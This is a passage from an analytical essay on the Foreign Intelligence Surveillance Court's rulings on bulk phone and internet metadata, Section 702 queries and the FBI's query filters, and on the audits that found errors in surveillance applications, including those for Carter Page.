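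Judge Malcolm Howard granted that application on 24 May 2006. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government argued that the law did not limit it to strictly relevant records. Howard's order (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2006) covered every call record the companies created. He addressed relevance in a single sentence, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records were relevant to authorised terrorism investigations, which is almost the wording of the statute. He understood the scale, since a footnote mentioned calls wholly within the United States, "including local telephone calls".

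So "relevant" came to cover nearly all of a phone company's call records in two steps. In 2004 a judge explained at length why a huge collection could be relevant even if only a small part of it would be useful. In 2006 another judge applied that conclusion to the phone calls of ordinary Americans and gave almost no reasons. The 2006 order limited access to approved NSA analysts and required reasonable articulable suspicion for each number they searched. Analysts later broke these rules on a large scale. The order expired after about three months, so the government had to keep returning to the court to renew it. In a statement that Donohue quotes, the government told an open court in late 2013 that fourteen FISC judges had found the records relevant on 34 occasions.

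Judge Claire Eagan's opinion of 29 August 2013 was the first full written justification of the phone programme. It came more than seven years after the first order and nearly three months after Snowden's leak. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), she recorded hearing argument from Justice Department lawyers and sworn testimony from FBI and NSA staff, but nobody appeared for the other side. She drew on the court's earlier rulings on internet metadata and reasoned that Congress had accepted the court's reading of the law by renewing the law without changes. The government released the 2006 order twelve days after the date of her opinion.

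Rulings of this kind are often called secret precedent. Judges and government lawyers rely on them as authority, but the people they affect cannot read them and so cannot dispute them. In 2004 the government was already citing earlier cases in which the FISC had authorised "overbroad" surveillance, but censors have removed the description of those cases from the released opinion. Courts normally rely on past decisions to avoid deciding every question afresh, but the FISC's approvals are seldom challenged, so a doubtful ruling can stand as authority for years.

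This also limits how much the 34 approvals prove. Each judge after the first knew that a colleague had approved the programme, and heard from the same applicant with no opponent, so the later approvals could easily repeat any mistake the first judge made. The reading they share may be right, but the number of approvals adds little to the case for it. The approvals would be strong evidence if fourteen judges had each studied the question anew and reached the same answer.

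### A larger programme after years of violations

The history of the internet metadata programme is the best evidence in the released opinions that the court's limits loosened over time. In 2004 the NSA said it would draw on data streams in which the communications it sought were relatively common, and Kollar-Kotelly relied on this. The government let the authorisation expire in the autumn of 2009, after serious breaches came to light. In 2010 it asked to restart the programme and collect much more data from many more places. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the collection would go beyond the streams chosen in 2004, and the vast majority of the communications, considered individually, would have nothing to do with counterterrorism.

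Judge John Bates found, in a passage Donohue quotes, that the NSA had exceeded its authority "continuously" during the earlier programme. He still approved most of the expansion, but refused to let the government use data that it knew, or had reason to know, it had collected illegally.

The two rulings show how a legal limit can erode even when no judge changes a rule or consciously gives the limit up. A defender of the court could say that Bates changed no rule, because a law that did not require a tight fit also permitted a looser one. Kollar-Kotelly compared the first request with an ordinary pen register and found it exceptional. By the time of the second request, the court had already approved the programme several times, so Bates could compare the request with that programme, from which it differed only in size.

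### Domestic messages and a third misstatement

Bates was much less accommodating the following year. In an opinion of 3 October 2011, he examined "upstream" collection under Section 702, in which the NSA takes messages from the main cables of the internet. The government had recently disclosed that the agency often acquired messages in bundles because it could not always pick out single ones. Some bundles included messages between people inside the United States. Bates found that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of wholly domestic communications each year. The court had not known this when it approved the programme in earlier years.

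Section 702 forbade the NSA to intentionally acquire a message if it knew at the time that everyone involved was in the United States. The NSA knew it would collect some such messages, but it could not tell which ones at the moment of collection. Bates read the statute generously and accepted that this collection complied with it. He was stricter about the agency's rules for keeping and using the bundles, which he held violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government wrote tighter rules that required the NSA to set the riskiest bundles apart and delete them sooner, and Bates approved them in November.

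In a footnote he complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. The two earlier disclosures concerned phone records and internet metadata. Donohue cites the opinion as one of several in which the court found that officials had misled it, and lists a further ruling, from September 2012, on upstream collection.

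The 2011 ruling is strong evidence that the court does not rubber-stamp the government's legal arguments, because a judge who had heard only the government's side ruled its programme unconstitutional. It is weaker evidence that the court reviews facts effectively, because all three disclosures came from the government, as did the admissions of 2000.

### Bulk phone records before an open appeals court

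Snowden's leak included an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The ACLU sued in New York. As a Verizon customer, it could show that the programme affected it. In December 2013 a district judge, William Pauley, sided with the government. On 7 May 2015 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed that decision in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

The appeals court examined the word "relevant", which Howard had dealt with in one sentence. It noted that the statute required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation", which implied a particular inquiry with some limits, but the government was collecting records in case they became useful in a future inquiry. The court also compared the programme with grand jury subpoenas, which allow prosecutors to demand documents on a similar standard of relevance. Such subpoenas can be very broad, but the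 judges knew of none that came near this scale, and they called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted".

The appeals judges also rejected the argument, which Eagan had accepted, that Congress endorsed the FISC's reading by renewing the law. Because that reading was secret, few members of the public could have known of it, and many members of Congress apparently did not. The judges held that legislators cannot consent to an interpretation they have not heard of. They did not decide whether the programme violated the Fourth Amendment.

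In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection of phone records after a six-month transition. According to the Brennan Center's list of released rulings, the FISC authorised the bulk collection again on 29 June 2015, until the new law took effect. Judge Michael Mosman wrote that the Second Circuit's decision did not bind the FISC and that he disagreed with it. He had the opposing arguments in front of him, so ignorance of them can't explain his ruling. He was also interpreting a new statute, in which Congress had arguably allowed the old programme to continue for a short time.

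### Whether a search for an American's messages needs a warrant

Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, was arrested in September 2011 as he was about to board a flight to Turkey. Prosecutors charged him with trying to support a terrorist organisation. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years. The government revealed only afterwards that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again, this time keeping the right to appeal.

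In 2019 the Second Circuit held that the government may collect emails between an American and a lawfully targeted foreigner abroad without a warrant. But the judges treated searching the stored emails for an American as a separate event that must itself be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. They compared such a query to the search of a mobile phone, for which police need a warrant even if they seized the phone lawfully. They worried that if officials could search a vast store of messages without any reason for suspicion, the practice would begin to resemble a general warrant, which lets officials search whatever they like. The judges had too few facts about the queries to decide the case, so they sent it back to the lower court.

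In December 2024, the district court ruled that such a query normally requires a warrant, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). The government had relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies if the search serves more than ordinary law enforcement and a warrant requirement is likely to hinder the collection of urgent information. The court accepted that the first condition was met. On the second, it noted that agents had run their queries over many months and that the government could not explain how applying for a warrant would have hindered them. The court would have found these queries unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

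The FISC, by contrast, held in 2024 that US-person queries do not need a warrant, because the rules for targeting, handling and searching the data, taken together, are consistent with the Fourth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service says that if the Second Circuit upheld the decision in Hasbajrami's case, agents could still search without a warrant under the FISC's reading, but trial courts in the circuit could refuse to admit what they found.

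In Hasbajrami's own case, the district court declined to suppress the evidence. It reasoned that the agents had followed procedures approved by the FISC and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. The closed court's approval therefore protected the government from the usual penalty when an open court later found the search unlawful. Hasbajrami gained nothing from winning the argument, and few defendants in his position would have much reason to spend a decade on such an appeal.

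### Why the open courts may have differed

Bulk phone records and US-person queries are the two clearest questions on which the FISC sided with the government and an open court did not. One-sided hearings may have contributed to the difference, since the FISC mostly heard only from the government while the open courts also heard an opponent, but several other factors could have contributed too.

The courts did not answer quite the same question about queries. The FISC reviews a set of rules before anyone applies them and asks whether the system as a whole is reasonable. The court in Hasbajrami's case reviewed particular past searches for information about one man. Rules that are acceptable in general can still produce an unreasonable search, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. They do conflict on whether a query normally requires a warrant.

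The timing of the rulings also matters. When the FISC first approved the bulk programmes, its judges were hearing about possible attacks on the United States from the officials responsible for preventing them. By the time the Second Circuit ruled, nearly fourteen years after September 2001, the phone programme was public and Congress was already debating its end. The same appeals judges might have decided differently in a closed hearing in 2006.

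The open courts also disagreed with each other. Pauley agreed with the FISC about phone records. On queries, the decision in Hasbajrami's case is the first to require a warrant, and the Congressional Research Service mentions an unpublished opinion that went the other way. Many earlier challenges never produced a final ruling on the merits. Reagan recounts that a district judge in Michigan held the Bush programme unconstitutional in 2006, but an appeals court threw the case out by two votes to one because the plaintiffs' claims of having been monitored were too speculative. The cases that reached a decision had unusually good facts for the challengers, such as a leaked order or a belated notice to a defendant, so a comparison based on them will make open courts look more independent than they usually are.

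The type of judge is a less likely explanation, since the FISC's members are federal district judges who hear contested cases the rest of the time. The Chief Justice may choose judges who are more sympathetic to the government than average, and the released opinions cannot rule that out. But such selection would explain a court that favored the government from the start, not one that became more deferential with experience.

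### Rulings against the government

The FISC has also read the law narrowly, most clearly when a company challenged a demand for help under Section 702. The law let the government make such demands only of an "electronic communication service provider". The unnamed company argued that it did not fit this definition when it provided one particular service. The FISC agreed in 2022, and the Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023. Both opinions are heavily redacted, so the service is still secret.

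In 2004 Kollar-Kotelly also faced a dispute over a definition, and said she would resolve any doubt in favour of the government's method. In 2022 the court held the government to the words of the statute. The presence of an opponent may explain the difference, but two cases aren't enough to establish this, because the judges, the statutes and the political climate also differed.

In 2024 Congress undid the company's victory by changing the definition. Brookings points out that it wrote a much broader one instead of simply adding the service at issue. Lawyers who had followed the case warned that this would extend the surveillance to places where the government was especially likely to pick up Americans' messages by accident. Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, promised to narrow the wording in a later bill, but that provision was dropped before the bill passed.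 As in 2002, the FISC had insisted on a limit and another branch or a higher court removed it, a pattern that a count of approvals would not show as deference by anyone.

The court was also strict in January 2025, when it refused to approve the FBI's classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause for every place or device. Kollar-Kotelly had cited the same requirement when she warned against extending her 2004 ruling to the contents of messages. At least on this point, the court had not extended that ruling's permissive reading to its older, stricter work.

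The refusal came in the court's 47th year, after the rulings for the company. The court went on to demand changes in 2025 to the Section 702 rules on drug trafficking, and in March 2026 it treated filtered searches as US-person queries. The released opinions fit better with the view that the court's strictness depends on the conditions under which it hears a case than with the view that judges simply grow more deferential over time. The court deferred most to the government when officials presented a new programme as urgent and nobody opposed them, and later judges built on those rulings. Several of its firmest decisions followed an opponent's argument or the government's admission that it had misled the court.

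## What happened when searches of collected data were put under rules

The judges who approved the bulk collection of metadata relied on the government's promise to search it sparingly. Their orders specified who could search the phone records, from what starting point and with whose permission. This part of the court's history most closely resembles query approval in confidential AI oversight, because the government already holds the data and someone must decide which searches to allow. NSA officials, judges and FBI supervisors have each made these decisions.

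### One search of the call records

Before an analyst could search the data for a phone number, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a reasonable articulable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. American police need the same degree of suspicion to stop and question somebody in the street. The standard requires specific facts, but much less evidence than probable cause. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISC Order BR 09 01* says officials should weigh those facts by "the factual and practical considerations of everyday life". A number stored in a captured courier's phone would probably meet the standard, but an analyst's hunch would not.

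The computer then traced that number's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, as in the internet programme. Until 2014, the NSA could go on to a third step. Nobody had to show suspicion about the numbers found this way.

If every phone has 40 contacts and no two phones share any, the search reaches 40 numbers at the first step, 1,600 more at the second and 64,000 more at the third. Counting the starting number, one official's decision opens the records of 1,641 phones after two steps and 65,641 after three. Real contacts overlap, which lowers these totals, but a search that passes through a busy switchboard can pick up thousands of strangers at once.

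NSA analysts examined the call patterns of 300 phone numbers in 2012. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that the agency's store of search results would therefore contain records involving over 120 million numbers, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *US Government Privacy Board Says NSA Bulk Collection of Phone Data Is Illegal*. That is about 400,000 for each starting number, as expected if every phone had roughly 75 contacts.

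An official could therefore examine each request closely and still open the records of a large part of the population. In the example with 40 contacts, stopping after two steps instead of three exposes one-fortieth as many phones. To get the same reduction by being stricter about starting numbers, the official would have to refuse 39 of every 40 requests.

### NSA officials as approvers, 2006 to 2009

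From May 2006, NSA staff approved the phone numbers used to start searches. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says judges renewed the programme about every 90 days, which would make about ten renewals by the end of 2008.

On 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA that covered the agency's "alert list", according to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009). The list contained phone numbers that interested the agency's counterterrorism analysts. Since the earliest days of the programme, the NSA had automatically compared each day's new call records with it. Most of the numbers had never passed the suspicion test. By the government's count, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11%, met it in mid-January 2009.

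Judge Walton demanded explanations from senior officials, including the director of the FBI, and asked for the name of everyone in the executive branch who had known. On 2 March he found that the NSA had checked the records daily against thousands of numbers that had not met the standard. This broke the court's order and contradicted the sworn statements of several officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*. The NSA explained that it had read the rule as covering searches of stored records but not automatic checks of incoming ones, a reading Walton rejected.

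Nobody had made the required finding for nearly nine-tenths of the alert list, but this does not show that the NSA's approving officials were lax. They may have examined every request they received with great care. Nor does it show that the judges had become too trusting of the agency's searches, since they did not know about them. The judges did trust the agency's description of its own system, and renewed the programme on that basis for more than two and a half years.

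### Judges as approvers, in 2009 and from 2014

Walton let the collection continue but no longer let the NSA decide which numbers to start searches from. In March 2009 the court ordered the government to file a motion for each number it wanted to search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *July 9, 2009 FISC Primary Order BR 09 09* (2009) required these requests to include the number and the facts behind the NSA's suspicion. If a threat was too immediate to wait, the agency could search first, but it had to notify the court in writing and describe the threat by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

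The court returned the decision to NSA officials in September 2009. That autumn Walton had to deal with further queries that did not meet the suspicion standard, and he worried that they could reveal the communications of Americans who were not under investigation. He ordered the agency to describe how it had run the queries. On 5 November he found that its reports were not detailed enough to resolve his concern, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

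The 2009 orders show that a court can approve queries one at a time, at least for some months and with an exception for emergencies. They set out what a request had to contain but don't record how many requests were approved, so we can't tell from them how strict the judges were.

In January 2014, after Snowden's leaks, President Obama announced that the NSA would again need the court's approval for each starting number, except in an emergency, and that searches would stop at two steps. ODNI's yearly reports give 423 numbers approved for searching in 2013 and 161 in 2014, a 62% drop.

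This fall may not be due to the judges, because the agency may have asked less often. It was under heavy public criticism in 2014, and an applicant who expects closer scrutiny holds back weaker requests, as Clarke argued about wiretap applications. The 2013 total may also include numbers that officials had first approved in earlier years. The figures do show that the workload was manageable. A court that handles a few hundred surveillance applications a year could also rule on 161 phone numbers, but it could not have ruled on the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, which in 2023 came to more than 150 a day for Americans alone.

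### The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data

Under Section 702, the agencies approve their own queries using a three-part standard. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search so that it doesn't return unnecessary material. These rules matter most for US-person queries. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (18 March 2025), the judge pointed out that such a query is usually run out of interest in an American who cannot have been a target of the surveillance, and adds to the intrusion on that person's privacy from the collection.

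The FBI broke these rules on a large scale. The best-known total, more than 278,000 improper searches, comes from an opinion that the FISC issued in April 2022 and the government released in May 2023. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) uses this and other official documents to list the people whose messages agents looked for without good reason. They include journalists, political commentators, government officials, members of Congress, a senior congressional aide, protesters of differing political views, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

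The number of improper queries can exceed the number of bad decisions because the FBI can run many searches at once under a single justification, in what is called a batch job. If two of the 50 phone numbers in a batch fail the standard, auditors count all 50 as violations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report that Justice Department auditors found tens of thousands of improper queries from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. The total should therefore be read with care, but batch jobs are also worrying because one bad decision could expose thousands of people.

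The design of the FBI's computers caused many other violations. Until the summer of 2021, a search of the bureau's systems included Section 702 data unless the agent remembered to exclude it. An agent running a routine check could therefore search intercepted messages without meaning to. The FBI then reversed the default, and its US-person queries fell from about 3.2 million in the first half of 2021 to 223,000 in the second. The new default does not account for all of this 93% drop, because nearly all the queries in the first half came from a few huge batches that one person ran while looking for possible victims of a Russian hacking campaign.

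Congress wanted a judge's approval for one kind of query. From 2018, the FBI needed an order from the FISC before it could read the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes by Americans. According to the board's staff, the FBI had not applied for any such order by September 2023, although the government had reported a handful of cases where it should have. Because agents did not apply in those cases, judges had no chance to be strict or deferential.

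### The rules of 2024

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules for the FBI. Many of the new requirements were already FBI policy, but prior approval for every US-person query was new. The NSA already required its analysts to get such approval.

An agent who wants to search for a Boston engineer's emails must now opt in to searching Section 702 data and write down the specific facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or an FBI lawyer must then approve the search. A lawyer must approve every batch job, however small, and every search for a religious figure. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, and no political appointee may give that approval. An agent may skip approval only if the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury.

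The FBI must record each search term that identifies an American. A team of seven FBI auditors checks these queries every week, and Justice Department lawyers must audit each one within 180 days. They look at the search term, the date, the agent's name and the written reason. Agents who repeatedly break the rules through negligence face escalating penalties, and a field office's compliance record affects its leaders' bonuses and chances of promotion.

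Congress also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or hand over in a court case. The earlier requirement to ask the FISC for an order depended on agents recognising when they needed one. The ban doesn't depend on agents applying for an order, but it still relies on the FBI to classify its own searches correctly.

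The recorded numbers have changed a great deal, as the board's staff show.

| Year | US-person search terms, FBI | US-person search terms, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

These are counts of search terms, not of how often anyone ran them, and the NSA's count excludes searches of metadata. The FBI's total fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, but it rose by about a third in the last year, when searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups went from 227 to 839. The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied this increase, but attributed it to operational need and agents' growing familiarity with the rules.

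The staff also worry that the rules now deter searches that agents ought to make. Justice Department officials suggested that the decline came from paperwork, fatigue with constant audits, and fear of punishment for an honest mistake. They had also heard that some agents read through the collected messages by hand instead of running a query. If so, the rules undermine the privacy they were meant to protect, because an agent who reads a foreign target's whole correspondence to find one American's emails sees far more private material than a query would have shown, and leaves no query for an auditor to check.

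### A filter that did not count as a query

From 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for storing FISA data had a function called the participants filter. After an ordinary search, an agent could open a menu of the people who had been in contact with foreign targets, see how often each appeared, and select one to read that person's messages. The FBI regarded this as sorting the results of a search the agent had already made.

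Suppose an agent searches for a foreign arms dealer and gets 4,000 messages, 12 of them exchanged with an engineer in Boston. If the agent types in the engineer's address, the 2024 rules require a written reason, approval from a supervisor or lawyer, a permanent record and two audits. If the agent instead filtered the results by picking the engineer from the menu, the same 12 messages appeared, but none of these rules applied and the official count would show only one search, for a foreigner.

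Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem with the filter in August 2024 while reviewing an FBI field office. The FISC mentioned the filter in an opinion that September and ordered the government to report on whether it involved queries. In February 2025 the department concluded that it did, because selecting a person started a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the filter off at the department's direction. It later rebuilt the filter so that each use triggers the normal prompts and leaves a record, and switched it back on after the department accepted the new version as compliant.

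How much harm the old filter did is disputed. The board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal because, except in rare cases, the agent could already have found the same messages in the results of the first search. The Justice Department assessed that most, though not necessarily all, searches made through the filter would have met the standard if the original search did. Its investigation found no positive evidence that agents had used the filter for improper searches of Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* welcomes the staff's account for demystifying the debate.

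This defence is reasonable about which messages the agent could see, but it does not account for why US-person queries are regulated at all. The government lawfully collected every message in these databases, so any US-person query only finds something the government already holds. The rules restrict singling out one American, and an agent does that whether he types the engineer's address or picks the engineer from a menu. The original search may also have had a good reason that did not apply to the engineer.

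The lack of evidence of abuse is not very reassuring either, because the system did not record each use of the filter. The department told the court that it lacked the historical data to check whether past uses were compliant. Demand Progress likewise complains that the government did not preserve an audit trail for the searches at issue in the court's 2026 ruling.

The filter resembles the alert list of 2009. In each case, engineers built a convenient function, officials classed it as something other than a query, and people used it for years without the approvals a query needed. Government lawyers discovered both problems by looking at how the system worked. Even a sceptical approver who read only the requests submitted would have missed them.

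### The ruling of March 2026

A year later the court was dealing with the same problem at several agencies. Its ruling of 17 March 2026 is still secret, so the public knows it only through press reports. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools the agencies had created "to allow analysts to process messages". The judge reportedly treated filtering down to one American's messages as a US-person query and told the agencies to re-engineer the tools.

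The FBI and NSA both use such filters, and the Brennan Center says the CIA does too. It adds that the FBI's tool differs from the one the Justice Department had shut down, and that the department seems to have approved this one. VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) relays WIRED's account that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

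EPIC, which is suing for the text of the court's opinion, refers to "major compliance problems". In unclassified talking points obtained by Nextgov/FCW, officials wrote more mildly that the court had found that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The administration had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problem. Until the opinion is public, outsiders cannot tell how many Americans' messages analysts read in this way, or whether the judge found that the agencies had broken the law or only that their plans for the coming year would do so.

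The court approved the programme for another year in the same ruling. It had acted similarly in March 2025 over a different system at the NSA. Analysts there could search Section 702 data using identifiers selected under Executive Order 12333, the president's general order on intelligence gathering, without confirming that each search met the court's standard. The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. After the judge called one government report on the matter insufficient, the government replied in December 2024 that its internal policies kept the searches within the rules in practice. The judge did not think the information provided fully supported this, and ordered another report by 1 May 2025. The judge still found the procedures likely to work lawfully on the whole, and approved them.

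This can be read as persistence or as deference. The judge did not accept the government's explanation and kept asking. But the searches continued during the correspondence, and a weak answer only brought the agency another deadline. A judge who reviews a whole programme once a year has to weigh a doubt about one computer system against everything else in the package. When Walton lost confidence in the NSA's searches of phone records in 2009, he could take away its power to choose starting numbers and let the collection continue. The reported order to redesign the filters is closer to his approach than the demand for another report.

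### How far to trust the 2026 figures

The most favourable account of the 2024 rules is the oversight board's report of 2 April 2026. It records a fall in FBI queries from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and a compliance rate of 98.5% for the FBI's US-person queries between April and November 2024. The rate was 98.66% for the full year to April 2025. About half of the failures concerned paperwork or approvals, as 99.3% of the queries met the substantive standard. The board's staff conclude that the reforms appear to be working but that it is too early to judge them fully.

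The board is meant to have five members, but President Trump removed three in January 2025, and only Beth Williams was left when the report came out. The board had approved the project in December 2024, while it still had a quorum, but it never voted on the findings. They are the work of its staff, published under a policy for periods when the board lacks a quorum. Most of the figures come from the agencies and the Justice Department's audits, so the lack of a vote does not make them wrong. But no members with other views tested the staff's conclusions, such as its judgment that the filter posed little risk.

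The report was also out of date on the most important point. Its analysis of the agencies' procedures stops with those the court approved in 2025. The court ruled on the newer filters 16 days before the report appeared, but the New York Times did not reveal that ruling until a week after the report came out.

The Brennan Center objects that the FBI's 2024 figures leave out every search made through the old filter, and that the 2025 figures from the FBI, NSA and CIA leave out searches made through the newer filters. It concludes that nobody knows the true number of US-person queries, and that the reported improvement in compliance "cannot be taken at face value".

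The objection is stronger against the compliance rate than against the decline. The old filter was in use from 2014, so the FBI's totals for 2022 and 2023 left out those searches too. If agents used the filter about equally often each year, the true totals were higher throughout but still fell steeply. The decline would be misleading only if agents used the filter more as the official route became more burdensome. They had a motive after April 2024, when the official route required a supervisor's or lawyer's approval and the filter required only a click on a menu. There is no evidence that they did, though without records there may never be any.

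The filter would also have had to replace some 50,000 searches a year to account for the whole fall. But some of the rise between 2024 and 2025 may reflect better counting, because the FBI now records each use of the rebuilt filter as a query.

The compliance rate is less reliable, because auditors calculate it only from the queries they can see. If agents in 2024 had used the filter on Americans as often as they ran recorded US-person queries, about 5,500 times, a rate of 98.5% would have fallen to about 49%, because none of those searches would have had the required approval. Nobody knows whether the real number was 50 or 50,000, so the published rate measures how well agents followed the rules when they knew they were making a US-person query.

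Mislabelling leaves a smaller gap. The Justice Department audits every query that the FBI has identified as concerning a US person, but the FBI usually relies on the agent to say so. In a quarterly report of December 2024, the government listed 2,275 US-person queries and 56 that agents had wrongly recorded as not concerning an American. The judge concluded in March 2025 that the FBI still needed to make these records more accurate.

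The evidence of improvement is fairly good for the searches that auditors could see. According to the March 2025 opinion, 31 of 4,732 audited US-person queries (0.66%) failed the standard. In broader reviews of 17 FBI divisions, which included searches for foreigners, 171 of 19,364 queries (0.9%) failed. One division accounted for 46 of these failures, in only 396 queries. Similar reviews found failure rates of 1.8% in 2023 and 4.2% in early 2024, so the rate has not fallen steadily, and it depends heavily on which offices the auditors visit.

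These rates also suggest that the number of improper searches depends more on how many searches the FBI runs than on how accurate its agents are. A 2% error rate would produce 60,000 improper searches among three million queries, but only about 150 among 7,413. The FBI could therefore have had a respectable compliance rate during its worst period, and much of the improvement since then probably comes from running fewer searches.

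A lawsuit by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, may produce further evidence. It seeks the FBI's records of possible violations between June 2023 and August 2024. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) reports that the bureau has found up to 39,650 pages. The page count does not measure the number of violations, and it may include duplicates. The FBI planned to release the first 128 pages in August 2026. At 128 pages a month, it would need about 26 years to release them all.

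## What audits found in the applications

When auditors check an FBI query, they compare one search with the agent's written reason for it. A surveillance application contains far more to check. In 15 applications that the Justice Department reviewed in 2020, the statements of fact averaged about 27 pages. A FISC judge can ask questions about those pages but has to rely on the government's sworn statement that they are accurate. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used the FBI's files to compare what agents had told the court with what the bureau knew.

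### The four applications to monitor Carter Page

The most thorough public check of this kind is *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). It examines the FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, whom the FBI suspected of working with the Russian government. The court authorised the surveillance in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017, for about 11 months in all. A different judge approved each application.

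The inspectors examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. In the applications, they checked whether the FBI had given the court every fact that bore on probable cause and whether each statement was "scrupulously accurate", as bureau policy required. They did not substitute their own judgment for the investigators'.

In August 2016 government lawyers thought the evidence was too weak to show that Page was a foreign agent. On 19 September the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm was paying to investigate Trump's links with Russia. They revived the request the same day. The claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on Steele's reports, and the FBI had nothing to corroborate the reports' allegations about Page.

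The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found 17 significant errors and omissions in the Carter Page applications. Seven were in the first application and recurred in every renewal, and the renewals added ten more. The most important concerned Christopher Steele's reliability and Page's denials.

| What the judges read | What the FBI knew |
|---|---|
| Page had been in contact with Russian intelligence officers. | Page had told another US agency about his contacts with one of them. That agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and an employee there thought he had been candid. |
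| Steele's earlier reports had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". | Steele's FBI handler said that most had not been corroborated and that no criminal proceeding had used them. The investigators had not asked him. |
| Page had secretly met two powerful Russians in Moscow. | In a recorded conversation with an FBI informant, Page had denied meeting either of them. |
| Page was a go-between for Paul Manafort, the campaign's manager. | Page had told an informant that he had "literally never met" Manafort. |
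| The FBI had interviewed Steele's main source and found the source "truthful and cooperative" (last two renewals). | The source had contradicted key allegations in Steele's reports. |

The last omission was among the most serious, because a reader would naturally conclude that the source had confirmed Steele's reports. The Justice Department's lawyers apparently concluded this too. In a July 2018 letter to the court defending the applications, they cited the interview as corroboration.

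The FBI had several chances to correct the omission about the other agency. In September 2016 the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked the FBI agent whether Page had ever had a relationship with that agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had told the FBI otherwise a month earlier. After Page told reporters in the spring of 2017 that he had helped US agencies, the FBI supervisor who was due to swear to the last application wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer obtained one by email but inserted the words "not a source" before forwarding it, and the supervisor signed the application. A judge's question about the relationship would have gone to the same people.

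DOJ OIG found no evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek surveillance, or that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone. But the agents did not satisfactorily explain why facts were missing from the applications. Some said they had not thought the missing facts important, which meant they had weighed the evidence themselves and the judge had ruled only on what they included.

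The inspectors did not speculate about whether the judges would have refused the applications if they had known all this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) reports that the Justice Department later concluded there had not been enough evidence for probable cause in the last two applications, "if not earlier". The department took no position on the first two. By its later assessment, at least two judges had approved surveillance of an American that the law did not allow.

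### Twenty-nine other applications

In December 2019, DOJ OIG began auditing other applications to find out whether the Page case was an exception. It might have been, since few investigations involve a presidential campaign. But more senior officials than usual had read the first Page application before it went to the court, so routine applications might be worse.

The auditors worked from the FBI's Woods Files. The bureau introduced these in 2001, after the court complained about false statements the government had admitted in 2000. For each application, the agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual claim. If the application says that the suspect in Chicago flew to Vienna in March, the file should contain evidence such as the airline's record. The agent and a supervisor sign a form confirming that they have checked the facts against the file. When the FBI asks for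 a renewal, the agent must check the old facts again as well as the new ones.

Auditors visited eight FBI field offices of different sizes. Those offices had submitted more than 700 applications concerning US persons between October 2014 and September 2019, and the auditors chose 29 that the court had approved. The sample roughly matched the FBI's overall mix of terrorism and spying cases and included only cases in which the surveillance had ended.

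Michael Horowitz, then the inspector general, reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020). The FBI could not find the original files for four applications, and in three of those cases did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained claims that the file contradicted or did not adequately support. They averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65. Some agents said that for renewals they checked only the new facts.

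Because a claim can be true even if its supporting document is missing, FBI and Justice Department lawyers searched the bureau's other records. They reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. For another 209 claims (the equal number is a coincidence), they found support that was missing from the Woods File. The FBI also looked for its files on more than 7,000 applications made since January 2015, and at least 183 of those files had been missing or incomplete.

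### How serious the errors were

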